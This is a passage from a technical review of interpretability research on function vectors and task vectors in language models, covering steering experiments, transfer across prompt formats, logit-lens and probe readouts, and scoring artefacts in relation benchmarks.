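A second argument is that function vectors lose their effect in late layers. The loss comes about two-thirds of the way through the model and is most abrupt in the largest models.

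Their measurements of individual words support the same conclusion. When they added the vector for capitals to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3, so Pretoria gained 3.4 on London. For Syria, "London" rose by 2.2. "Pretoria" was not among the five tokens that rose most, and the fifth rose by 3.8, so Pretoria gained at most 1.6 on London. A constant vector that went straight to the unembedding would change the gap between two words by the same amount for every country, apart from a final rescaling. The change differed between these two countries, so the later layers must be combining the vector with the country.

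The researchers also decoded each function vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, as the logit lens does. The vector for plurals gives high scores to plural nouns, so perhaps it works only by making those words more likely. To test this, they trained new vectors to reproduce the scores. Matching the top 100 words gave an antonym vector with 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original. Matching all 50,000 or so words raised antonym accuracy to 40%, but accuracy for capitals was only 29%, compared with 83% for the original. The later layers evidently respond to features of the vector that hardly affect the decoded words. Some of the loss could also come from the new vectors' length, which the decoded scores may not determine because layer normalisation removes it.

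### Where a model does seem to add an offset

Merullo and colleagues found a vector in GPT-2 Medium that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". This vector is much closer to word arithmetic. They saw the same abrupt change from subject to answer for capital cities, capitalisation and past tenses in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

They tested such a vector on new subjects by taking it from a single example and using it to replace the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23. Their nonsense prompts repeated a string like "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China", so the subject was the expected next word. The capital city's typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The correct answer came first in 21.3% of cases for capital cities, 53.5% for capitalisation and 7.8% for past tenses.

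The vector most often failed by having no real effect, which happened for 37% of countries. In GPT-J the method worked well for capitalisation but less well for the other two tasks. The evidence for an offset in these two models is therefore good for capitalisation, moderate for capitals, and weak for past tenses if the answer has to come first.

Todd and colleagues take their vectors from attention heads, which bring information from the examples, and insert them at early layers. The vectors of Merullo and colleagues come from feed-forward networks, act in late layers, and require the subject to already be the top-ranked token in the model's intermediate prediction. The two kinds of vector may belong to successive stages of one process, in which the heads' output specifies that the task is to name a capital and this leads a later feed-forward network to add the offset. Showing this would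 require inserting a function vector and checking whether the offset appears.

Another result from Merullo and colleagues would fit this division of labour. When they removed the last 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a 70-layer model, accuracy on a task about coloured objects fell by 73 points, to 1%, if the answer had to be capitalised. It fell by only 17 points if the model could copy the answer unchanged from the prompt. Function vectors for extractive tasks in GPT-J also work about equally well at most layers, as one would expect if those tasks depend less on the later feed-forward networks.

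### Replacing the whole hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a vector closely related to the function vector. As Todd and colleagues note on their project page, the two preprints appeared on the same day. Hendel and colleagues prompt the model with examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They save the entire hidden state at the last arrow after some layer L. Then they run the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replace the hidden state at the arrow after the same layer with the saved one. The model should answer "Yellow".

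The dummy query matters because a state taken from the prompt about corn might already contain "Yellow". The saved state can supply the task but contains no information about corn, so the later layers have to get the color from the word "Corn".

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples. Without either, they got only 10–20% right. In LLaMA 13B, for instance, accuracy on capitals was 17% without examples, 84% with the task vector and 86% with examples. For antonyms, the figures were 19%, 74% and 80%. The gap between the task vector and examples was larger for choosing the last item in a list, where the figures were 7%, 70% and 92%.

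This seems at odds with the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from averaged hidden states, but two differences in method would favour the task vector. Hendel and colleagues replaced the existing hidden state, which also removes whatever the model was about to output, whereas Todd and colleagues added to it. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model on separate development data. The function vector is more specific, though, because it contains the output of a few identified heads instead of everything at one position.

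Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. With examples of past tenses and the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples, so the model was relying mainly on the vector.

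### What can't one task vector do?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mixed tasks with their inverses. For example, a prompt might pair a with A but B with b, so that the model has to switch the case of each letter. Llama-7B got every item right after ten examples but scored 55% with a task vector, choosing the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. With a vector, it had scored 91% when the task was only to capitalise and 99% when it was only to lowercase. On switching between verbs and their "-ing" forms, it scored 80% with examples and 41% with a vector.

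Antonyms were an exception, at 73% with the vector and 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a task vector acts like one blended example (x̄, ȳ), and the model applies the matrix W = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of ȳ. If W takes x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c², so c must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks W can perform are therefore copying a word and negating its vector, and antonyms could be a case of negation.

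The theory cannot be literally true of Llama, because a rank-one matrix could not produce 26 different capital letters either. The derivation assumes simplified transformers with linear attention. But the experiment is still valid without the theory, and it changes what the antonym argument proves. Antonyms rule out a constant offset, but the computation the vector triggers could be as simple as flipping a sign, which is a linear operation. Hernandez and colleagues' affine map for antonyms matched GPT-J 69% of the time, which is consistent with that. The claim that the triggered computation is nonlinear therefore depends more on the late-layer results.

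### Adding and subtracting tasks

Function vectors may have an arithmetic of their own, in which the terms are tasks instead of words. Todd and colleagues illustrate it with the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. From the vectors for these, they build one for a fourth task:

v(last-capital) = v(last-copy) + v(first-capital) − v(first-copy).

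This works exactly if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that transforms it. Subtracting first-copy then cancels "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital", so the answer should be Paris. The four vectors form a parallelogram, like the word vectors in a perfect analogy.

The table compares this composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task. For this comparison, Todd and colleagues scored every item, including those the model gets wrong when given ten examples.

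| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, direct vector | GPT-J, composed vector | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, direct vector | Llama 2 70B, composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| First letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Capitalised word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
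| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

For capitals, GPT-J was right nearly twice as often with the composed vector as with ten examples. Perhaps the model often fails to infer a two-part task from lists, and the vector makes that step unnecessary. But composition failed for French in both models, and for past tenses and plurals in GPT-J, where the direct vectors were also poor. The success with capitals did not extend to Llama 2 13B, where the composed vector scored 37% and the direct one 73%.

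In word analogies, a nearby word could be right by accident. That is less likely here because the vectors in the sum should give France, Rome or Italy, not the correct answer, Paris. But an imperfect first-capital vector might sometimes give the last country's capital, so its score on the combined task would be a useful baseline.

### Fine-tuning the vector

Averages over heads need not give the best vector for a task. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, start from a function vector and train it on word pairs, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They add v at layer 12 and adjust it to minimise

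loss = cross-entropy of the right answer + λ‖v‖,

where the first term is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and the second discourages long vectors. The smallest tasks needed only about 20 pairs. For the 79 relations in SemEval-2012 Task 2, which include abstract ones such as cause and effect, they used ten pairs each.

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on new pairs. The 15 simple tasks, including capitals and antonyms, come from the collection by Todd and colleagues. For these, the model's top answer must be correct. For SemEval, an answer counts if it is among the model's top five.

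| Model | Simple tasks, no vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector | SemEval, no vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1% | 17% | 62% | 1% | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-J | 5% | 54% | 87% | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 68% | 89% | 8% | 43% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 66% | 90% | 11% | 33% | 61% |

Each SemEval relation has too few pairs for the original method, so Kang and colleagues extracted one vector for each of ten broad relation types and then fine-tuned it for each relation within that type. This favours fine-tuning in the comparison, since part of the gain may come from having a more specific vector. Each relation also has only about three to five test pairs, though there are 79 relations to average over.

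Fine-tuning raises the same problem as training a probe. The better scores show that a constant vector can make the model perform a relation, but the model itself may never produce that vector. Training from a random vector generally worked less well, and the larger models needed more training to reach similar scores, so the original vector was at least a useful starting point.

Kang and colleagues then compared the vectors with human judgements of which word pairs have similar relations. People rate black–white as more like happy–sad than like happy–joyful, for example. The researchers inserted vectors while the model read each pair, recorded the outputs of the attention heads in the next layer, and measured how much these outputs differed between pairs. The table gives the correlation with human ratings in two experiments that used different relations.

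| Model | Experiment 1: no vector | Original | Fine-tuned | Experiment 2: no vector | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned vectors match human judgments best, but some of this agreement may come from how the vectors are assigned. If each pair gets the vector for its own relation, as the experiment seems to require, two antonym pairs get the same vector and will look similar however the model represents the words. The correlations without a vector measure the model's own representations more fairly. In the fine-tuned result, the similarity between vectors for different relations is more informative, because the researchers did not set it by hand.

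They also combined the vectors to solve analogies whose relation was not in the training set. Given nose : scent :: antenna : ?, they insert each of 118 fine-tuned vectors in turn and record how probable it makes "scent" after "nose". A learned affine map turns these probabilities into weights w, and the composite vector is the weighted sum

v = Σ w(z) v(z), over all relations z.

They then add it to the model to complete the second pair, where the expected answer is "signal".

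On 40 analogies between distant subjects like this one, the composite vector raised the share with the right answer in the top five from 42.5% to 61.0% in GPT-J and from 57.5% to 74.0% in Llama 3.1. GPT-J reached 56.5% without the learned map, so most of its gain came from the vectors themselves. On 374 questions from American college entrance tests and preparation materials, GPT-J gained 16 points and Llama 3.1 gained 6. The composite vector made little difference on 40 easier analogies between close subjects, and it lowered Llama 3.1's score on the encyclopedic relations in BATS from 87% to 82%. Kang and colleagues suggest that models solve such questions by ordinary association between words, and that the vector makes them rely on it less.

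## Do function vectors survive a change of prompt, and can they be read?

A function vector for antonyms may represent the relation itself, or only one way of asking for it. Todd and colleagues tested 20 templates, but these differ only in labels and punctuation, so the results can't show which is true. Later studies varied much more, including the language of the prompt, the type of question and whether the prompt contains examples.

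### Open questions and multiple choice

*Causality ≠ Invariance* covers seven relations, such as antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in three formats. Two are open-ended, one with English examples and one with French or Spanish examples. The third is multiple choice in English, and the model answers with the letter of one of four options. The researchers used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and chose the heads for their function vectors much as Todd and colleagues did.

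Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation gave vectors nearly at right angles to each other. Vectors from the same type of question were much closer together, with a mean cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the model had to write out the chosen word, so having to answer with a letter does not explain the separation.

Two vectors can share a linear representation of a relation and still have a low cosine, though the researchers argue that a shared representation would show up in the cosine. For example, the cosine of (10,0,1) and (0,10,1) is only 0.01. If the first two numbers encode the format and the third makes the later layers produce an antonym, both vectors have that effect. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that vectors from different formats can point in very different directions and still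 have some of the same effect, at least when moved from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts. They took each head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open-ended English prompts with corrupted examples. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. The reverse transfer raised it by at most 0.02.

### Heads that follow the relation

The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to look for heads that respond to the relation whatever the format. For each head, they made a table of the cosines between its outputs for every pair of their 1,050 prompts. They then made a second table with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. Here is a made-up example with four prompts, which form six pairs.

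| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Cosine, head X | Cosine, head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open – antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Past tense, open – past tense, multiple choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Antonym, open – past tense, open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, multiple choice – past tense, multiple choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Antonym, open – past tense, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
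| Antonym, multiple choice – past tense, open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Head X scores 0.83, the maximum here because the column of 1s and 0s has so many ties. Head Y scores 0. If the second table instead marked pairs that share a format, the scores would swap.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that score highest for relations. These heads are in much the same layers as the ones that make up function vectors, but few heads belong to both sets. The top-five lists had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. Concept vectors group by relation, but the researchers chose the heads for that property, so adding the vectors to a prompt is a more informative test.

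In this test, the prompts gave three examples of one relation and then two of translation from English to French. Models usually continue with French. The researchers added a vector for the first relation to see whether the model would follow that relation instead. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% before the intervention. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with an antonym vector, in percentage points.

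| Examples used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | sweet, +56 | sweet, +49 |
| Open-ended, French | su, +31; dou, +27 | sweet, +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | sweet, +35 |

("Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet".) The function vector evidently contains the format along with the relation. The language part seems quite general, since function vectors from Spanish examples favoured French answers almost as much as those from French examples did. With concept vectors, the prompt determines the language. In a Spanish test, a concept vector from English examples made the model produce Spanish antonyms.

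However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and none of their top heads was among the most effective when the researchers moved outputs between formats. They seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but not to introduce one. Concept vectors would therefore score poorly on a benchmark based on zero-shot accuracy, but higher than function vectors on one based on similarity across formats. The effects also depend on amplifying both kinds of vector, which the researchers multiplied by 10 or 15 after choosing the strength that worked best on antonyms.

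### Examples and instructions

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" specifies a task without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions and from examples for 50 of the datasets that Todd and colleagues used. Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so to rank the heads, Davidson and colleagues replaced each instruction with a string of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

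In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. However, examples and instructions mostly relied on different heads. The top 20 heads for each had four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap there is greater than expected by chance. The best heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that the processing of instructions is spread over more heads.

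Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which may mean that each holds information the other lacks. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one type of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. Heads chosen with instructions usually worked fairly well with outputs recorded from examples, but the reverse worked less well. This suggests that the heads that process instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

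Instruction vectors worked better in models trained to follow instructions. In the OLMo-2 family, they improved after training on demonstrations of good answers, and again after training on preferences between answers. In three cases, a vector from the trained model also substantially raised the base model's accuracy. Those base models could already carry out the task when given the vector, but they could not reliably produce it from an instruction.

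### Rewording the prompt

Nadaf tested changes of wording on a larger scale, using the 12 tasks with eight templates each. Adding each template's vector to prompts written in the other seven gives 56 transfers per task, or 4,032 across the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

These vectors are not sums of selected heads. Nadaf took the whole hidden state h at the last token and calculated

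v = mean(h with five examples) − mean(h without examples)

over the same 15 inputs, then added αv to new prompts, with strengths α from 0.5 to 5. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama, leaving out three tasks on which the vectors hardly worked.

| Task | No examples, no vector | Five examples | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 85% | 89% |
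| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| English → Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| Country → capital | 8% | 84% | 67% | 63% |
| Object → colour | 3% | 49% | 36% | 37% |
| Capitalise | 7% | 86% | 41% | 35% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 36% | 34% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 36% | 32% |

The vectors lost little when the wording changed, except for Spanish and, to a lesser extent, past tenses. Matching the style of the two templates (two questions, for example, rather than a question and the function-like "antonym({X}) =") made no detectable difference. Some templates produced worse vectors than others. For capitals, "{X}'s capital city is" scored 22% even on its own prompts, while "country_capital: {X} →" scored 88%. How well a vector worked on its own template correlated with how well it transferred, with coefficients of 0.80 to 0.93.

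The models' abilities mattered at least as much as the type of task. On naming a thing's category, as in apple → fruit, the vectors scored 9% in Llama and 90% in Gemma. When given five examples, the models scored almost the same, 9% and 92%. Before running any models, Nadaf predicted that the vectors for capitalising a word and for naming its first letter would fail, but both predictions were wrong for most of the models.

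Similar vectors did not transfer noticeably better than dissimilar ones. The correlation between the cosine similarity of two templates' vectors and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models. In a regression that already accounted for the task, adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. An earlier study by Nadaf, with three tasks and one model, found a correlation of −0.57, which now looks like an accident of the small sample.

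The new result also has a weakness. The reported significance levels imply that each pair of templates counts once for every layer tested, 16 in Llama and Mistral and 21 in Gemma. Adding any vector in a late layer may do little, so mixing late layers with effective ones could hide a relationship between how well the vectors agree and how well they work. A separate comparison at the best layer supports the conclusion better. The eight vectors for spelling a word backwards were more alike than those for any other task, but they hardly worked.

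These transfers are consistent with the near-perpendicular vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. Rewording "The opposite of hot is" leaves the expected answer as "cold", while asking in French or offering lettered options changes what the model has to write.

A more serious doubt is that the vectors may not encode the relations at all, since every template already names its task. Llama answered only 8% of the prompts about capitals without help and 84% with examples. The examples probably did not teach it the capitals or make it clear that capitals were wanted. They may mainly have led it to answer immediately with a single word. A vector that had only this effect would transfer between templates very well. Adding the antonym vector to a template that asks for a past tense could rule out this explanation. Todd and colleagues did something similar when their antonym vector overrode a sentence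 asking for a synonym. Without such a test, the 4,032 transfers show that the vectors are robust to wording, but not that they encode the relations.

### Does the logit lens find the answer?

Nadaf then compared steering (adding the vector) with reading (applying the logit lens to the model's hidden states). Each of the 72 combinations of task and model counts as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeds 10%. It counts as readable if, at some layer, the correct first token is among the lens's top ten for more than 10% of the prompts. Nadaf expected some combinations to be readable but not steerable.

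Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. In ten, steering worked but the lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. The largest gaps were for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where steering scored 96% and the lens 5%, and for capitals in the base version, where they scored 88% and 6%.

The lens might fail because middle layers encode the answer on a different scale from the last one. A tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, Nadaf trained one that multiplies every number in the state by its own factor and adds a constant, so that the result resembles the final state. Of 14 steerable but unreadable combinations, 13 remained unreadable. (The count is 14 here instead of ten apparently because this check scores the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment by its first token.)

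A stronger check used a small neural network as a probe, tested it on held-out inputs, and compared it with a control task that had shuffled labels. An answer counted as readable if it was in the probe's top ten at least 10% of the time and the probe beat the control by five points. By this standard, five of the ten combinations were readable. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, for example, the probe found the first letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. The other five stayed unreadable, and Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through pathways that none of these decoders can detect.

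The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker than the counts suggest, mainly because the lens readings come from prompts without the vector. The gap between 88% and 6% therefore compares a steered model with an unsteered one. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, and Llama without a vector rarely names the capital, so there is little for the lens to detect. The tuned lens does not fix this, because it is trained to match the final state of the same unsteered model.

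Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of colours it could read rose from 1% to 92%, so the vector does lead to a readable answer there. For capitals in the base Llama, the highest reading at any later layer was 8%. If the capital were the model's next token in 88% of cases, the lens would read it at least that often at the last layer. The discrepancy probably comes from the scoring, since the lens is applied only to the next token, whereas a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the next five.

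The scoring of first letters, which account for three of the ten combinations, has another problem. An answer of up to three tokens counts as correct if it contains the right letter, so an answer that just repeats the word could be marked correct.

The probe's failures are not very informative either. Three of the five concern colours. The dataset has only about eight colours, so a list of ten can include all of them, and the control will match the real probe whether or not the hidden state encodes the colour. A fourth concerns synonyms, which have many possible answers. The probe learns the possible answer tokens from its training items, so it can hardly name a word that is not the answer to any of them. Plurals have the same problem, and on them the probe never got above 8%, although the plain logit lens reached 68% to 90%.

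The choice of settings also favours steering. For each template, Nadaf picked the best layer and strength from at least 128 combinations, using the same 50 items that gave the score. A vector that is right 5% of the time would score above 10% on 50 items about once in 26 tries. Selecting settings this way can't produce a score of 88%, but it can push a weak result over the threshold.

The matrix then uses the best of the eight templates, although its stated definition calls for their average. With average steering scores and the published lens scores, nine combinations are steerable but unreadable and eight are readable but not steerable. This recount is somewhat biased against steering, because the lens scores still come from the best template. Even so, the ratio of ten to three depends heavily on whether steering is scored by the best template or the average.

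The evidence about the vectors themselves holds up better. When the vectors were decoded through the unembedding, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". For every model, the share of these tokens that were correct answers, averaged across tasks, was at most 3.5%, even though some of the vectors had over 90% accuracy. The layer where the vectors worked best also came well before any answer became readable, typically by 12 layers. Both findings are consistent with Todd and colleagues' argument that a function vector triggers later computation and does not contain the answer.

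### One position or many?

Function vectors act at a single position, the last token of the prompt. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, seem to show that changing one position cannot switch the model's task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one task, such as repeating a word, and replaced the hidden state at one position with the average state from another task, such as writing a word in capitals. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they changed. Yet a simple probe on the hidden states at the end of the last example classified the prompt's task with 100% accuracy.

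Replacing the layer 8 states at every token of the examples made the model switch in 96% of 50 tests. Replacing only the states at the examples' outputs gave 94%, and replacing only those at their inputs gave 0%. This fits the finding by Todd and colleagues that the heads behind function vectors attend mostly to the examples' outputs.

The 96% rate is for one pair of tasks, from capitals to repetition. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Success depended on the form of the answer. The rate was 0% between two versions of the capitals task, one of which ended each answer with a full stop, but 90% between "word word" and "word, word". Cheng and Zhang infer that the examples' tokens encode a template for the output rather than an abstract task. This would also help explain why multiple-choice and open-ended prompts give such different function vectors.

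The 0% result is narrower than the title suggests. Cheng and Zhang changed the last token of the final example and the first token of the new question, but not the last token of the whole prompt, where Todd et al. and Hendel et al. intervened. The examples of a competing task that remained in Cheng and Zhang's prompts can't be the main reason for the failure, since Hendel et al.'s vectors mostly overrode competing examples.

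*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the position matters. The prompts had lines starting with "Q:" and "A:". The researchers took the hidden state at each of these formatting tokens from a prompt with examples and put it at the same place in a prompt without any. In three sizes of Gemma 3, only the state from the colon just before the answer reliably restored performance on the task. States from the other tokens restored almost none on most tasks, even though a linear probe could identify the task from all of them almost perfectly. The probe stayed accurate on tasks that share a vocabulary, though differences in vocabulary may have made other tasks easier to identify.

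The two studies are therefore consistent. The example outputs hold the task information early in the model, at about 30% of its depth in Cheng and Zhang's experiments. Attention heads then bring it to the last token, where a single state is then enough to set the task. In most other positions, one can read the demonstrated task from the state but cannot use the state to set the task. However, Li and colleagues partly restored some tasks by moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the final colon.

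A single state is not enough for every task. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the state at the final colon became more effective as the prompt gained examples, as did the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On those two tasks, even after 32 examples, the state recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. When a prompt required a different operation on each of several words, the state usually supported only the first. The model seemed to prepare each later operation at the comma before that operation's answer. Most of the relations in function-vector benchmarks have short answers that need only one step, so the method's success on them may not extend to longer tasks.

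### Heads that oppose the right answer

A function vector adds up the outputs of several heads. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some heads involved in a task work against the right answer. Wang gave three small Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum exceeds seven, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang looked for heads whose output depended on the examples' labels and measured how each affected the right answer. Counted separately for each task and model, 54 heads supported it ("writers") and 27 opposed it ("cancellers").

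Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of task and model. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both changed nothing, so testing only the whole set would have made it seem irrelevant.

However, the models did poorly on these tasks, scoring between 55% and 61% with two possible labels. If the rules and numbers are drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on one task and 71% on the other. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift towards the common label rather than from better use of the examples.

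The original method would probably exclude most cancellers, because it keeps the heads with the largest positive effect, whereas Wang selected heads differently. But it averages each head's effect over many tasks, so a head could qualify by helping with most of them while hurting one. Heads do change roles between tasks, as one group of cancellers from the number rules supported antonyms, and removing it reduced the correct antonym's score by 1.56. A single list of heads for all relations may therefore suit some relations less well than others, and those relations would score lower for reasons unrelated to geometry.

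### Scoring the whole distribution

All these studies judge a vector mainly by whether it produces the right answer or makes it more probable. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose to measure how closely it reproduces the effect of the examples it replaces. For a set of examples Z, they calculate

d = average over inputs x of KL(P(answer | x, Z) ‖ P(answer | x, v)),

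where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first distribution comes from the model with the examples in its prompt, and the second comes from the model with the vector v instead. Like faithfulness for affine maps, this measures agreement with the model, so it needs no correct answers.

They compared four kinds of vector, including those of Todd and colleagues and of Hendel and colleagues, on four text-classification tasks in two models. For each kind, they drew 20 sets of 30 examples. Sets that gave a lower divergence tended to give higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6.

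The measure is computed from only the permitted labels, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "positive" 72% and "negative" 8% after examples, but 0.9% and 0.1% with a function vector, with the rest spread over other words. Both pairs rescale to 90% and 10%, so the divergence is zero, even though the model with the vector would almost certainly write something other than a label. For tasks such as capitals or antonyms, where any word could be the answer, the comparison would have to cover the whole vocabulary.

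Kwon and colleagues also designed a method to reduce the divergence, which improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier kinds of vector across eight classification tasks and five models. It uses regression to find a matrix W that predicts how examples would change the final hidden state h of a prompt without them. The method then adds the vector Wh to h. Because Wh depends on the input, the result, h + Wh, is a linear map of h rather than a constant offset. The vector is added after the last layer, so it can't trigger any later computation. A vector can therefore closely reproduce the effects of in-context learning without working like a function vector.

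## Which results are artefacts of the datasets and the scoring?

In OLMo-3-7B, the affine map from people to their universities is faithful for 59% of subjects, which looks like moderate evidence that the relation is linear. A map that ignored the person and always returned "University" would get the same score. Rohweder and colleagues report that 29 of the dataset's 69 universities have names beginning with this word, and that the model gives it as its first token for 54 of the 91 people. Because faithfulness compares only first tokens, the constant map would agree with the model in

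54 / 91 = 59.3%

of cases. The real map may do better than this for some people, but the score is no evidence that it does.

### Answers that share a first token

Rohweder and colleagues measure this problem with a collapse rate, the share of a relation's distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. The rate is 45% for universities, 58% for fathers and 61% for mothers, and it exceeds 25% in six of the 47 relations. In GPT-J's vocabulary, the problem does not affect 33 relations, including capitals and antonyms, because every object has a different first token. Hernandez and colleagues had pointed out the problem themselves.

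Shared tokens make scores too high, because a map can be marked correct when it gives the wrong university, or the wrong mother with the right first name. Inflated scores can't explain why the maps for mothers and fathers fail. Those maps match OLMo-3-7B only 7% of the time, even though they only have to get the start of the first name right.

The most extreme case is presidents' years of birth and election, for which Rohweder and colleagues at first got perfect scores. OLMo's tokenizer splits "1743" and the space before it into a space, "174" and "3", so the map and the model agreed every time because both produced a space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. These scores still seem to test only the decade, because the first token is now "174".

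First-token scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong. When Rohweder and colleagues scored answers against the true city, OLMo's "Sao Paulo" counted as wrong because "Sao" and "São" are different tokens.

Moving the shared part of the answer into the prompt, as with the space, could also help with universities. After "studied at the University of", the next token has to distinguish Oxford from Michigan, though this prompt only fits people whose university has a name of that form. Scoring complete answers would be a more general fix, which Rohweder and colleagues recommend but don't test. This is easier for edits than for faithfulness, because after an edit the model can continue until it has written the whole name.

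### What would a constant answer score?

Random guessing, the baseline that Hernandez and colleagues use, can make a poor map look good. Their map from landmarks to continents matched GPT-J 56% of the time, but always answering "Antarctica" would have done better. About 701 of the 947 landmarks are in Antarctica. With eight examples set aside, GPT-J named the right continent for about 798 of the remaining 939. Even if all eight examples and all of GPT-J's errors were landmarks in Antarctica, "Antarctica" would still be the answer for about 551 of those 798, or 69%. Edits with the same matrix succeed 91% of the time, which suggests that the matrix contains more information about continents than the map's predictions do.

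Leaving out this baseline makes a relation with few answers look more linear than the evidence warrants. The repair is to report m, the share of subjects for which the model gives its most common answer, and to rescale the faithfulness f:

adjusted score = (f − m) / (1 − m).

The adjusted score is 0 for a map that always gives the most common answer and 1 for a map that always agrees with the model. The university map scores 0. For capitals in OLMo-3-7B, the faithfulness f is 87.5% and the most common answer's share m is about 1/24, so the adjusted score is 87%. GPT-J's map from personal characteristics to genders has a faithfulness of 77%, but with two possible answers m is at least 50%, so the adjusted score is at most 54%.

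### Mistaken identities

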